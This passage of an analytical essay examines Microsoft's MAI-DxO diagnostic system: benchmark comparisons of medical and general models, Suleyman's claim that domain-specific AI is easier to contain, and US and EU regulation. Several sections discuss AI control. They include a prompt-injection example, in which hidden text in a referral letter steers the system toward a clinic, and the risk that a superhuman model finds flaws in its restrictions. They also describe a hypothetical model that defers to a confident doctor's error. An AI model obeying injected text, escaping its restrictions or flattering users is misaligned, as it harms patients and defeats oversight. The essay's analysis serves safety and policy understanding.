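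MedGemma started with Gemma 3's general weights, and its developers used distillation to add medical knowledge without trying to remove anything. A student model that started with untrained weights and saw only medical answers would probably end up narrower. A hospital could run that student without a general model, but the developer would still have needed one as the teacher.

A developer could also try to erase the non-medical knowledge from a general model. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well such a model diagnoses disease. Deciding what to erase would be hard, because a diagnostician needs probability, chemistry and the ability to follow a rambling story, all of which are useful in many other fields too. MAI-DxO also needs a model that can play five roles and keep a list up to date, and neither of these is a medical skill.

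### How far did medical training take MedGemma?

Two sets of multiple-choice questions give an idea of what the extra training added. MedQA has 1,273 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. MedXpertQA has 2,450 harder ones from a source that Google didn't use in developing MedGemma. The Gemma 3 and MedGemma models in the table have 27 billion weights each.

| Model | Type | MedQA | MedXpertQA, text questions |
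|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | general | 74.9% | 15.7% |
| MedGemma | Gemma 3 with medical training | 86.2% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general, frontier in 2025 | 93.9% | 43.1% |
| o3 | general, frontier in 2025 | 93.3% | 54.6% |

MedGemma made about 45% fewer errors than Gemma 3 on MedQA, but only about 12% fewer on MedXpertQA. Part of this difference may be because MedGemma had trained on other MedQA questions and on new ones that imitated them. Google also gave MedGemma extra computing time for each answer and doesn't list any for Gemma 3, so the medical training may account for only part of the improvement.

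On the harder questions, o3 scored more than twice as high as MedGemma. Since o3 produced the best results in Microsoft's preprint, replacing it with MedGemma would probably have made MAI-DxO less accurate. This is a guess based on exam questions, and only a run on SDBench could confirm it. The experiment would be fairly simple because anyone can download both MedGemma and Gemma 3 and compare them with the same prompts.

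Size could explain much of the gap. DeepSeek-R1, a general model with 671 billion weights, scored 91.0% on MedQA, less than five points above a medical model about one twenty-fifth its size. A better test of medical training would be to apply it to a frontier model and compare the model before and after.

### GPT-4 against the first medical models

Microsoft researchers made an early case for general models. In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2 had leading scores on medical exam questions. Google built it by further training its general PaLM 2 model in medicine. Its prompts also included worked examples written by experts, and many of its answers took 44 calls to the model.

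In 2023, Nori and colleagues developed Medprompt, a way of prompting GPT-4 without changing its weights. With this method, which o1-preview later surpassed, GPT-4 set new best scores on all nine sets of medical questions they tried. It passed 90% on MedQA for the first time, nine points above its score with a simple prompt, and made 27% fewer errors than the best earlier method using a specialist model.

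GPT-4 wrote the worked examples from questions and their correct answers, so the researchers didn't need clinicians to write them. The researchers held back a fifth of the questions until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest. Nothing in the method was specific to medicine, and they also applied it to exams in law, accounting and electrical engineering.

The study undermined the assumption that excellent medical answers need special medical training. However, it didn't compare a general model with a purely medical one, because Med-PaLM 2 was a general model with medical training added. GPT-4 may also have been a stronger model than PaLM 2 to begin with. Medprompt did use medical material, because it showed GPT-4 similar questions from medical training sets. One of the co-authors worked at OpenAI and most of the others at Microsoft, its commercial partner, so both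 companies had an interest in the result.

### Frontier models against clinical products

Newer research has tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two assistants that doctors already use to answer clinical questions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared them with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 test items, and the general models did better.

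The team's study, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, tested the newer GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the general models again performed better. According to a company blog post, iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, the systems answered 500 questions from MedQA, then 500 items from HealthBench, which measures how well answers match clinicians' expectations, and finally a set of real clinical queries. OpenAI created HealthBench, so its own model may have had an advantage, but that would hardly explain the results for Gemini and Claude.

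The two products may themselves run on general models, with a search of medical literature added. If so, the study mainly shows that adding such a search doesn't guarantee better answers, and it provides little evidence about models that learned medicine in training.

JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, reported that both companies objected to the study. OpenEvidence alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws" and asked the journal's editors for a retraction and a public apology. The accusation needs its own evidence because it comes from a company whose product lost. Evidence is also needed for any claim that one product is better than another in everyday practice.

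The preprint Real-POCQi reached the opposite conclusion, placing OpenEvidence ahead on all five qualities it measured. It used real queries from OpenEvidence's own platform. iatroX points out that the two studies drew their real queries from users of different products, which could have skewed both results, and that they also used different graders and model versions. Doctors may well ask a literature search tool different questions than they ask a chatbot.

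Neither study is closely relevant to MAI-DxO, because a system that answers a doctor's question well may still be poor at deciding what to ask a patient next.

### Where medical models do well

The closest evidence to SDBench comes from AgentClinic, a set of simulated consultations. A model takes the patient's history, interprets the examination and names a disease, while GPT-4o plays the patient and helps measure the results. Sellergren and colleagues report that the larger MedGemma beat human physicians on 215 cases and came close to much bigger models. On 200 further cases from hospital records, which Google hadn't used in development, medical training improved the score by 10.8%.

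This is a good result for a model of that size, and it suggests that a medical model could work inside MAI-DxO. The comparison with physicians is less impressive than it seems, because the 215 cases derive from MedQA and MedGemma had trained on similar questions.

The smallest versions of Gemma 3 and MedGemma, with 4 billion weights each, did badly at AgentClinic because they had trouble following its instructions, and MedGemma's medical training didn't fix this. MAI-DxO's instructions are more elaborate, so a small medical model would probably fail to run the panel, however much it knew about disease.

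MedGemma's clearest advantage is with images. On microscope pictures of tissue, it chose the right answer 71.6% of the time, compared with 42.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On photographs of the retina, the scores were 75.3% and 27.7%. MedGemma had trained on other pictures from the same collections, which helps explain the wide gaps. But it also led on chest X-rays from a source it had not trained on, by 49.9 to 37.0 on a scale that penalises both missed findings and false alarms. Gemini did better on skin conditions.

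SDBench contains no images, so a medical model's ability to read them would not raise MAI-DxO's score there. In a hospital, a medical model could read images and pass its findings to a general model, a combination that Sellergren and colleagues also suggest. The general model would still make the diagnosis.

Results from single specialties are mixed. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma often ranked second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The researchers warn against concluding that medical training is ineffective, since the models also differed in age, size and overall ability. They also say that training on a narrow range of text can make a model lose some of its general reasoning ability, which would be a serious drawback for diagnosis.

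*GastroGPT*, a 2025 study, found that a language model customised for digestive diseases clearly outperformed general-purpose models. Experts who didn't know which model had produced each answer gave GastroGPT an average of 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Google's Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. GastroGPT scored highest on six of seven clinical tasks, the exception being planning follow-up care. However, the 2,240 ratings covered only ten simulated cases, and the general models were already old when the study appeared. The experts also rated how useful the answers were, a looser standard than SDBench's comparison with a known diagnosis.

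A hospital might choose a medical model even if it were somewhat less accurate. It can run MedGemma on its own computers, keep patient data on site and leave the weights unchanged as long as it likes. With fixed weights, it wouldn't have to retest MAI-DxO whenever an outside company replaced its model. The smallest MedGemma also cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in Google's comparison, but that version couldn't manage a simulated consultation.

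### Microsoft's own general models

Microsoft has started to build models that could replace OpenAI's. On 2 June 2026, *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced seven of them, including the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft trained it from scratch, without distillation from other companies' models. In Microsoft's blind comparisons, people preferred its answers to those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

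Microsoft has not reported running MAI-Thinking-1 or any other model of its own in MAI-DxO. Сизов names five companies whose models Microsoft tested for the *Science* version, and Microsoft isn't one of them, though the list is incomplete.

An outsider with a licence for the journal's cases could run part of this experiment by testing MAI-Thinking-1 with the baseline prompt. Suleyman said that the new models would be available through OpenRouter, which SDBench's published code uses. A high score would suggest that Microsoft can do without OpenAI. But MAI-Thinking-1 also writes software and solves mathematical problems, so MAI-DxO would still be running on a general model.

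### The Mayo Clinic model

The same announcement described a more direct attempt at a medical model, which Microsoft is developing with the Mayo Clinic, a large non-profit US hospital group. Mayo will own the model. Suleyman wrote that its clinical reasoning would reach a level that "today's general-purpose systems simply cannot match". Three years earlier, Microsoft's researchers had used GPT-4 to argue that a model didn't need medical training to get top exam scores. Both claims could be right, since exam questions are a small part of medicine, but Microsoft has published no results for the new model.

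Mayo Clinic says it is contributing clinical expertise and patient data with identifying details removed, including records that follow people over time. Microsoft is contributing its AI and cloud technology. Mayo's own clinicians will use the model first, and Microsoft plans to offer it to other organisations later.

Those records are the best reason to expect more from this model than from earlier ones. General models can learn from published papers, but they are unlikely to have been trained on Mayo's files. Records that cover several years can show what became of vague complaints, including those that turned out to be nothing, which journals seldom report. A model trained on many such records might be less prone to suggesting a rare disease for every patient. SDBench can't detect that fault because all its patients are ill.

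The partners have not said which model, if any, they are starting from. In the CNN report *People are flooding AI chatbots with health questions*, Duffy describes a model "trained specifically on medical data" and contrasts it with chatbots that learn from the wider internet. The phrase could equally mean training a model on medicine from the start or further training a general one.

The plans make further training of a general model more likely. According to Duffy, the partners want to build an assistant that explains diagnoses and next steps to patients on the hospital's website, and the model might also improve health answers in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Both uses require fluent everyday language, which a model would learn slowly from clinical records. Microsoft's Frontier Tuning service already trains its general MAI models further on customers' own data. An MAI model would be an obvious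 base for Mayo's model, though this is conjecture.

Mayo Clinic has built much narrower systems before. Duffy mentions smaller models that help to detect heart disease and pancreatic cancer. In January 2025, Mayo announced larger models, working with Microsoft Research on X-rays and other scans and with the chip company Cerebras on genetic data. A model that handles only scans or only DNA sequences is much closer than MedGemma to being purely medical. But it can't question a patient or weigh its result against a blood test, so it could assist MAI-DxO but not run it.

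Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* presents the Mayo project as building on MAI-DxO but doesn't say whether the new model will play the panel of doctors. If it does, and it beats GPT-5.5 after starting as a general model, the result would show that medical training can improve a general model, but not whether a model built only for medicine could do the job. Microsoft could partly answer that question by publishing what the model started from and how well it still performs outside medicine. The wait for such a result may be long, since Suleyman told CNN that it would take "many years" to make the model accurate enough for people to trust it with high-stakes health questions.

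## Does a medical system built on a general model stay within medicine?

MAI-DxO uses a general-purpose model for a medical task but doesn't remove the model's other abilities. Diagnosing patients does not make GPT-5 worse at writing software, for example. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has nevertheless presented MAI-DxO as an early example of superintelligence for a single field and argued that such AI would be easier to control. MAI-DxO supports that argument only under some definitions of "confined to medicine".

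### Suleyman's claim

The argument comes from *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), an essay of 6 November 2025, when Microsoft AI announced a team to work on superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human performance. Suleyman began by saying that people would have to contain any such system, meaning secure and control it, and align it, meaning make it care enough about humans not to harm them. This work would never end, because the system would keep improving. He wrote that nobody he had met could give a reassuring answer about how to guarantee its safety.

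His alternative is "humanist superintelligence", by which he means systems that "are problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with limits on how far they act on their own. He called Microsoft's diagnosis paper "a great directional example". He wrote that the approach "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" because Microsoft envisions a series of superintelligences, each focused on one domain.

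Later in the essay, Suleyman predicted that medical superintelligence would arrive within a few years, and wrote that MAI-DxO showed the value of "this narrower form of domain specific superintelligence". He credited the 85% score to "our orchestrator, MAI-DxO" without mentioning o3 or OpenAI, so a reader would not learn that a general-purpose model had made the diagnoses. He also wrote that human doctors "max out at about 20%", but 20% was their average, and the best doctor got 41% of cases right.

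Suleyman's essay makes the safety claim in a strong form and in a weaker one that is much easier to defend. In one passage, he writes that humanist superintelligence delivers the benefits of science "without the 'uncontrollable risks' part". Near the end, he only hopes that a focus on specific domains and "real restrictions on autonomy" can "avoid some of the risks".

Suleyman (2025) repeated the idea in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an article for the commentary site Project Syndicate, writing that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence" rather than on a system that could endlessly improve. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman also told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that could "run away from us", according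 to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. That promise is about control and would apply equally to a system that isn't limited to one field.

The essay combines two worries about superintelligence: that it would keep improving itself, and that it would know "every aspect of our science and society". MAI-DxO doesn't improve itself, because its model's weights stay fixed while it works. But this isn't due to its medical focus, since GPT-5's weights also stay fixed when someone uses it to plan a holiday. GPT-5's breadth of knowledge is much closer to what Suleyman fears than that of a purely medical system would be.

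Not all of his examples are "domain specific" either. Alongside medicine and clean energy, he listed an AI companion for everyone that would help people "learn, act, be productive and feel supported", which covers most of life.

### Four meanings of "confined to medicine"

A developer could limit a system to medicine in four ways, each with a different means of enforcement.

| Limit on | Meaning | What enforces it |
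|---|---|---|
| Ability | The weights hold only medical ability | The way the developer trained the model |
| Requests | The interface accepts only medical requests | Instructions to the model, or a filter in front of it |
| Permissions | The system has only medical tools and access | Ordinary software outside the model |
| Use | The owner sells the system only for medicine, and customers use it only for that | Contracts, laws and checks on customers |

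A system can have one of these limits without the others. A company that sold an ordinary chatbot only to hospitals would limit the chatbot's use but not its ability. A model that knew only medicine would have limited ability, but a careless hospital could still connect it to staff email.

Descriptions of medical AI are often ambiguous. For example, Mayo Clinic calls the model it is developing with Microsoft "purpose-built for healthcare", which could describe what the model can do or only what it will be used for.

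### Does the model have only medical abilities?

MAI-DxO doesn't meet this standard. Its best results came from o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which can also write computer programs and draft contracts. King and Nori write that the orchestrator "sits above underlying language models". It sends them text and reads their replies, so it can't remove anything from their weights.

GPT-5.5 solved far more of the journal's cases with the panel than with the short baseline prompt, although its weights were the same, so the short prompt had left some of its diagnostic ability unused. The panel's prompts likewise leave the model's programming ability unused, and a different prompt would bring it out again.

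Limiting the weights to medicine would prevent some kinds of harm better than others. A purely medical model couldn't break into a computer network, because its weights wouldn't contain the necessary knowledge. But medicine includes toxicology and the study of infections, so a poisoner might still be able to use the same model to learn which substances are hard to detect. Even a model limited entirely to medicine would need some control over who used it and what they asked.

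### Does the interface accept only medical requests?

In Microsoft's tests, MAI-DxO received only case summaries and the Gatekeeper's replies. Nobody could ask it for a computer program or a poem, so the results don't show how it would respond.

The panel's prompts steer the model towards diagnosis, but prompts are a weak safeguard. A language model receives both its instructions and its source material as text, and it can confuse the two. An attacker can exploit this by hiding a command in a document, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a referral letter might contain a line in tiny white type telling the system to recommend a particular clinic. Such an attack was unlikely in SDBench, where the Gatekeeper supplied the case information, but a hospital system would read letters, records and messages from many people.

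A hospital could add a filter that checks each message before it reaches the model, but patients' accounts of their illnesses include much that doesn't sound medical. In the hand-sanitizer case, the decisive clue was a household product. A filter that excluded everything outside medicine would probably remove clues like that, and a looser one would let unrelated requests through.

### Does the system have only medical tools and permissions?

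MAI-DxO is most nearly confined to medicine in the actions it can take. In SDBench, its three actions (asking questions, ordering tests and giving a diagnosis) produce only text, which goes to another language model. The published descriptions include no tool for browsing the web, running programs or sending messages. If GPT-5 wrote a malicious program during the panel's debate, the program would remain in the transcript and would not run.

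A hospital could tighten the limits further by making MAI-DxO choose tests from a fixed list of billing codes, with ordinary software rejecting any order not on the list. This would probably rule out few of the tests it would otherwise order, since nearly all the test orders in SDBench matched a standard billing code. Questions to patients would be harder to restrict because a useful question can take almost any form.

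A system with few permissions can still do harm. An unnecessary biopsy can injure a patient, and a doctor may trust an explanation that sounds confident but is wrong. These are medical errors, though, and hospitals already have ways to catch them, such as asking a second doctor to review an order.

Microsoft would probably have to give its medical systems more permissions to achieve its larger goal. Suleyman expects medical superintelligence to combine diagnosis with "highly capable planning and prediction in operational clinical settings". A system that plans a hospital's work needs access to records and schedules, and one that adjusts treatment needs some control over drug orders. The essay promises restrictions on autonomy but doesn't specify them, so MAI-DxO's three actions are a poor guide to how limited its successors would be.

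### Do people use it only for medicine?

MAI-DxO has so far stayed within medicine, because it is a research project that Microsoft has tested only on medical cases. However, its procedure would suit other work. An engineer looking for a fault in an aircraft also lists possible causes, seeks evidence against the most likely one and prefers cheap tests to expensive ones. Someone could rewrite MAI-DxO's five roles for that job and keep the same underlying model. Microsoft's researchers had already applied Medprompt, their earlier prompting method for medical exams, to exams in law and accounting.

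Microsoft also reaches the public mainly through general products. King and Nori wrote that people start more than 50 million health-related sessions a day in its consumer products, such as Bing and the Copilot chatbot. If Microsoft put MAI-DxO into Copilot, a patient could ask the same chatbot about a rash and a tax return. The diagnostic part could keep its own restrictions, but the whole product would not be medical.

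Restricting how MAI-DxO is used also doesn't restrict the model underneath. OpenAI can sell GPT-5 to a bank or a games studio while a hospital uses it for diagnosis.

### The argument from dependence

MAI-DxO's dependence on other companies' models leads to an argument against calling it domain-specific:

1. MAI-DxO achieved its best results with general-purpose models.
2. The weights of those models hold abilities far beyond medicine.
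3. Orchestration doesn't change the weights.
4. Therefore, the best versions of MAI-DxO contain abilities far beyond medicine.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and good evidence supports all three. The first is true partly because nobody has published a test of MAI-DxO with a model built only for medicine. The second is clear from how people use these models every day. The third describes how Microsoft designed the system.

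The argument shows that MAI-DxO's abilities don't stop at medicine. This doesn't by itself refute Suleyman's claim that domain-specific systems are easier to contain. That would also require showing that a system is easier to contain only if it lacks abilities outside its field. This premise is much more open to dispute, because people routinely make capable things safer by restricting what they can reach.

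Suleyman could reasonably reply that he never relied on narrow ability alone, since his essay also calls for restrictions on autonomy. But if those restrictions make MAI-DxO easier to contain, they would also make GPT-5 easier to contain in any other job, such as checking invoices. A "medical superintelligence" built this way would be a general model with a restricted job, and containing it would depend on how well the restrictions held.

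### What does not follow

The argument doesn't show that a superhuman system with only medical ability is impossible. Chess programs have far surpassed human players without being able to do anything else. Medicine is a harder case because a diagnostician has to understand ordinary language and life. No purely medical model has yet rivalled the frontier models at diagnosis, but developers have put much more effort into general models, so the lack of a rival is only weak evidence that one can't be built. If a purely medical model beat GPT-5.5 inside MAI-DxO, the argument's first premise would no longer hold.

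Limits on use may still be worthwhile despite this argument. A hospital pharmacist knows how to poison someone, so hospitals lock up dangerous drugs, record who takes them and have a colleague check the order. These measures reduce the risk without changing what the pharmacist knows. Limits on MAI-DxO's permissions could work similarly, as long as the model couldn't get around them.

Whether the extra abilities are dangerous in a particular setting is also a separate question. GPT-5's knowledge of contract law poses no obvious threat on a hospital ward, but skill at finding flaws in software could pose one if the ward's computers gave the model a way to use it.

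### The case for relying on limits

The best argument for Suleyman's position is about the deployed system, because a model can harm someone only through what it has access to. A diagnostic tool can work by reading a patient's record, asking questions and suggesting tests, while a doctor decides what to do. In Microsoft's Boston study, patients receive their usual care, so MAI-DxO will have no authority over treatment.

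A narrow job also makes misbehaviour easier to spot. An AI agent that writes software normally connects to servers and changes files, so a monitor has to judge whether each action served a legitimate purpose. A diagnostic system has no reason to do either, so a simple rule could block the first attempt and alert someone, without having to interpret the model's reasoning.

The benefits also don't have to wait for a general solution to alignment. According to Сизов, Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health work, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in medical care was the growing gap between demand for expertise and its supply. If a restricted system can narrow that gap safely, delaying it until researchers know how to control every possible superintelligence would do patients considerable harm. Suleyman makes a similar appeal in his essay, promising AI that serves people "regardless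 of the status of frontier safety and alignment research".

This case is convincing for a system like today's MAI-DxO, but less so as the underlying model gets stronger. Software that restricts a model can contain mistakes, and a model with superhuman programming skills might find one that its developers had missed. A purely medical model couldn't do this, however good it became at medicine. The difference between lacking an ability and lacking permission to use it is therefore small for a weak model but could be large for a superhuman one. If Microsoft reaches medical superintelligence by moving MAI-DxO to ever stronger general models, this difference will grow along the way.

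People may also loosen the restrictions themselves. A system saves more time if it can order a routine blood test without waiting for a doctor's approval, so after a year without serious mistakes, a busy hospital would have an obvious reason to remove the approval step. Each change like this might be sensible, but together they could leave the system with far more freedom than anyone had tested.

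### The case against pursuing medicine through general models

Another objection is that if better diagnosis requires stronger general models, somebody has to build those models, and restrictions on the medical product don't limit their other uses. Even if MAI-DxO were perfectly contained, a fraudster could still use the same model, or someone could run it as an autonomous agent elsewhere. This objection is an inference from Microsoft's results rather than the published position of a named critic.

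The results only partly support the "if". Some model changes raised accuracy a lot, but replacing o3 with GPT-5 made little difference, and the panel greatly improved GPT-5.5's score without changing the model. Some medical progress can therefore come from using existing models better.

Microsoft's defenders could add that OpenAI would have built GPT-5.5 anyway. Diagnosis is one use among thousands, and a hospital that adopts an existing model hardly affects whether the next one gets built. This argument is strong as long as Microsoft only uses models that other companies would have made regardless.

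The case that Microsoft's medical system stays within medicine is weaker now that the company builds its own general models. When Microsoft launched its humanist programme, Suleyman described a plan to build safer, more human-centred frontier models, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). So the programme included general models from the beginning. 박 reports that Microsoft is now moving its scattered health research teams into Microsoft AI, the division that makes those models. On its website, Microsoft AI promotes its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, partly by citing its results on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

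This doesn't show that Microsoft is careless, but its medical AI relies on general AI rather than replacing it, despite what the phrase "domain-specific superintelligence" might suggest. Medical benefits could even become a reason to speed up general development, since a stronger general model might save more patients.

Suleyman's more recent remarks concern AI in general. In *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports his prediction that models will surpass people at many or most kinds of digital knowledge work by 2028 at the latest. Suleyman described safety, alignment and containment as "the only thing that matters". He also said that Microsoft deliberately stays two or three months behind the frontier because being at the front costs so much. The delay could let Microsoft learn from other companies' mistakes, but it doesn't narrow what Microsoft's models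 can do, since they would have roughly the abilities that the leading models had a few months earlier.

### Microsoft's code and other companies' models

Microsoft has also proposed a safeguard that doesn't depend on limiting a model to one field. On 14 September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets boundaries for how its in-house models behave (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Such a code could help with the problem that medical restrictions don't address, because it would apply to a Microsoft model outside medicine too.

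But the code would not have applied to the models in MAI-DxO's published tests, because it covers Microsoft's own models and not those Microsoft hosts for other companies (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). MAI-DxO would come under the code if it ran on a future Microsoft model, but if it ran on GPT-5 with the same prompts and permissions, its underlying model would be trained to OpenAI's rules.

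Microsoft has also tested MAI-DxO with Claude, whose training Suleyman criticises. Anthropic trains Claude with a constitution, a document that discusses whether the model might deserve compensation or need to consent to its role. Lichtenberg reports that Suleyman thinks a model would be far harder to control if it consulted its own feelings before acting. Whether or not he is right about Claude, MAI-DxO's prompts can't undo that training. A hospital that chose Claude as the underlying model would get Anthropic's decisions about how Claude should behave along with its medical knowledge.

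## Who is responsible for such a system, and which rules reach the underlying model?

If a hospital used MAI-DxO on patients, Microsoft would be responsible for the product, and the hospital and its doctors for how they used it. The company that trained the underlying model would have its own duties, but these mostly concern dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, not the quality of a diagnosis. Medical device rules apply to a product based on the purpose its maker sells it for, while frontier-model laws apply to the developer of a general-purpose model regardless of how customers use it. There are few links between the two bodies of law, and in the United States the main one is still a proposal.

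No hospital can buy MAI-DxO yet. King and Nori wrote in 2025 that it would first need safety testing, clinical validation and regulatory review. But Microsoft already sells clinicians tools for dictation and radiology, and Сизов reports that the company sees MAI-DxO as an extension of that work.

### One deployment and its four parties

Suppose a US hospital buys MAI-DxO for its emergency department. The underlying model is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in Microsoft's data centres. MAI-DxO questions the patient and suggests tests and a diagnosis, and a doctor decides what to do.

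| Party | Can inspect | Can change | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training data, training records and weights | The weights, and which versions it offers | Its own supply of the model |
| Microsoft | The panel's prompts, the logs, and the model's replies to any test | Prompts, budgets, permissions and the choice of model | The product, for every customer |
| Hospital | Patient records, outcomes, and whatever logs its contract provides | Who uses the system, and which records and orders it can reach | The product on its own premises |
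| Doctor | The recommendation, the debate behind it, and the patient | The decision about each patient | Nothing beyond their own use of it |

OpenAI knows the most about how the model learned medicine, but it may never see a patient's case or the panel's prompts. The doctor, who can examine the patient, has no way to inspect the model.

These powers would change with a different model. If another company ran the model on its own servers, Microsoft could stop sending it requests but couldn't keep it running after that company withdrew it. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so Meta couldn't switch off a copy that a hospital was already using.

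Suppose a patient arrives with back pain, MAI-DxO misses a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, and the doctor sends the patient home. The model may never have listed a tear as a possibility. Dr. Stewardship may have vetoed the CT scan because Microsoft or the hospital had set a tight budget. The hospital may have supplied an outdated record, or the doctor may have accepted the advice without reading the reasons. A log of the debate would help distinguish these causes, particularly a vetoed scan from a disease the model never listed.

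An American court would have to divide liability under ordinary malpractice and product liability law. In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. An underlying model would probably count as a component, so OpenAI could be liable alongside Microsoft.

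### When is MAI-DxO a medical device?

US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use. A general-purpose assistant isn't a device merely because people ask it about rashes, but the same model can become part of a device when it is built into a product sold for diagnosis.

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that helps doctors make decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that it last revised on 29 January. Software must meet four conditions to escape regulation as a device:

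- It doesn't process medical images or signals such as a heart trace. MAI-DxO meets this condition as tested, because it reads written findings, but a version that read the scans itself would not.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement. Software that advises patients remains a device.
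- It allows the professional to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The FDA considers this unrealistic for urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time.

The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a professional a list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The same applies to software that gives one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, provided that the professional reviews and finalises it. This second case is relevant to MAI-DxO, which might seem to break the third condition because it commits to a single diagnosis.

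A text-only MAI-DxO might therefore avoid FDA review if Microsoft sold it to family doctors for puzzling but stable patients. In an emergency department, it would probably count as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. If Microsoft offered MAI-DxO to patients through Copilot, it would also be a device, although the FDA regulates some low-risk software more lightly. All of these products could use the same underlying model.

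Even the family doctor's version may not qualify for this leniency. The FDA excludes software that bases a specific diagnosis on information nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. GPT-5.5's medical knowledge comes from its training text, and a doctor can't trace a particular judgement back to a textbook. The guidance may rule out such a model, or it may apply only to the patient information and references that the software uses on the case. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address.

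European law is stricter about decision support. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need a third-party assessment. Microsoft would have to manage risks and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. The hospital would have to assign competent people to oversee it. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act's original start date for them is 2 August 2027, and amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 allow a delay until August 2028.

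The high-risk rules indirectly affect the underlying model in one respect. The maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. OpenAI would then have to give Microsoft enough information for the medical assessment, though the Act leaves much of the detail to their contract.

### Which rules apply to the model's developer?

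The AI Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, and three American states have passed laws for the largest frontier developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the newest state laws.

| Law | Main duties for the developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model, inform companies that build on it and summarise its training content; for the most capable models, also assess serious risks and report incidents | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
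| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |

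Even among the models that Microsoft tested, the deadline for complying with the European rules depends on the release date. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, before the rules began, so the company has until August 2027 to make that model comply. GPT-5 came out five days after the rules began and got no grace period.

California's law covers the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. If MAI-DxO missed the same cancer in hundreds of patients at different hospitals, the harm could exceed that threshold, but it would not be the kind of incident the law describes. The European definition is broader because it includes serious effects on public health.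 It might cover a fault that reached patients through many products, but probably not one hospital's mistakes.

Microsoft wouldn't take on OpenAI's duties by adding MAI-DxO's panel, because the panel doesn't change the model's weights. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Microsoft does have a developer's duties under each law for any in-house models that meet that law's thresholds.

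Some faults can go undetected under both bodies of law. For example, training might leave a model too ready to agree with anyone who sounds confident, so that in a hospital it adopts a senior doctor's mistaken first guess. The state laws don't require a developer to look for this fault, because it isn't a catastrophic risk. A medical regulator would find it only if the tests included doctors who were confident and wrong.

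On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments open until 19 October. The paper lists limited visibility into other companies' models among the risks, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA also asked what to expect of a device maker that doesn't control the underlying model, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical*.

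One suggestion is a "master file", in which a developer such as OpenAI would give the FDA confidential information about its model. Reviewers could then consult the file when a company applied to sell a device that used the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective. This would improve on the current system, but a developer that preferred to keep its training methods secret could decline to file.

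The paper has no legal force. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that the FDA might need new powers to carry out some of its ideas about monitoring devices after sale.

### Replacing the model after approval

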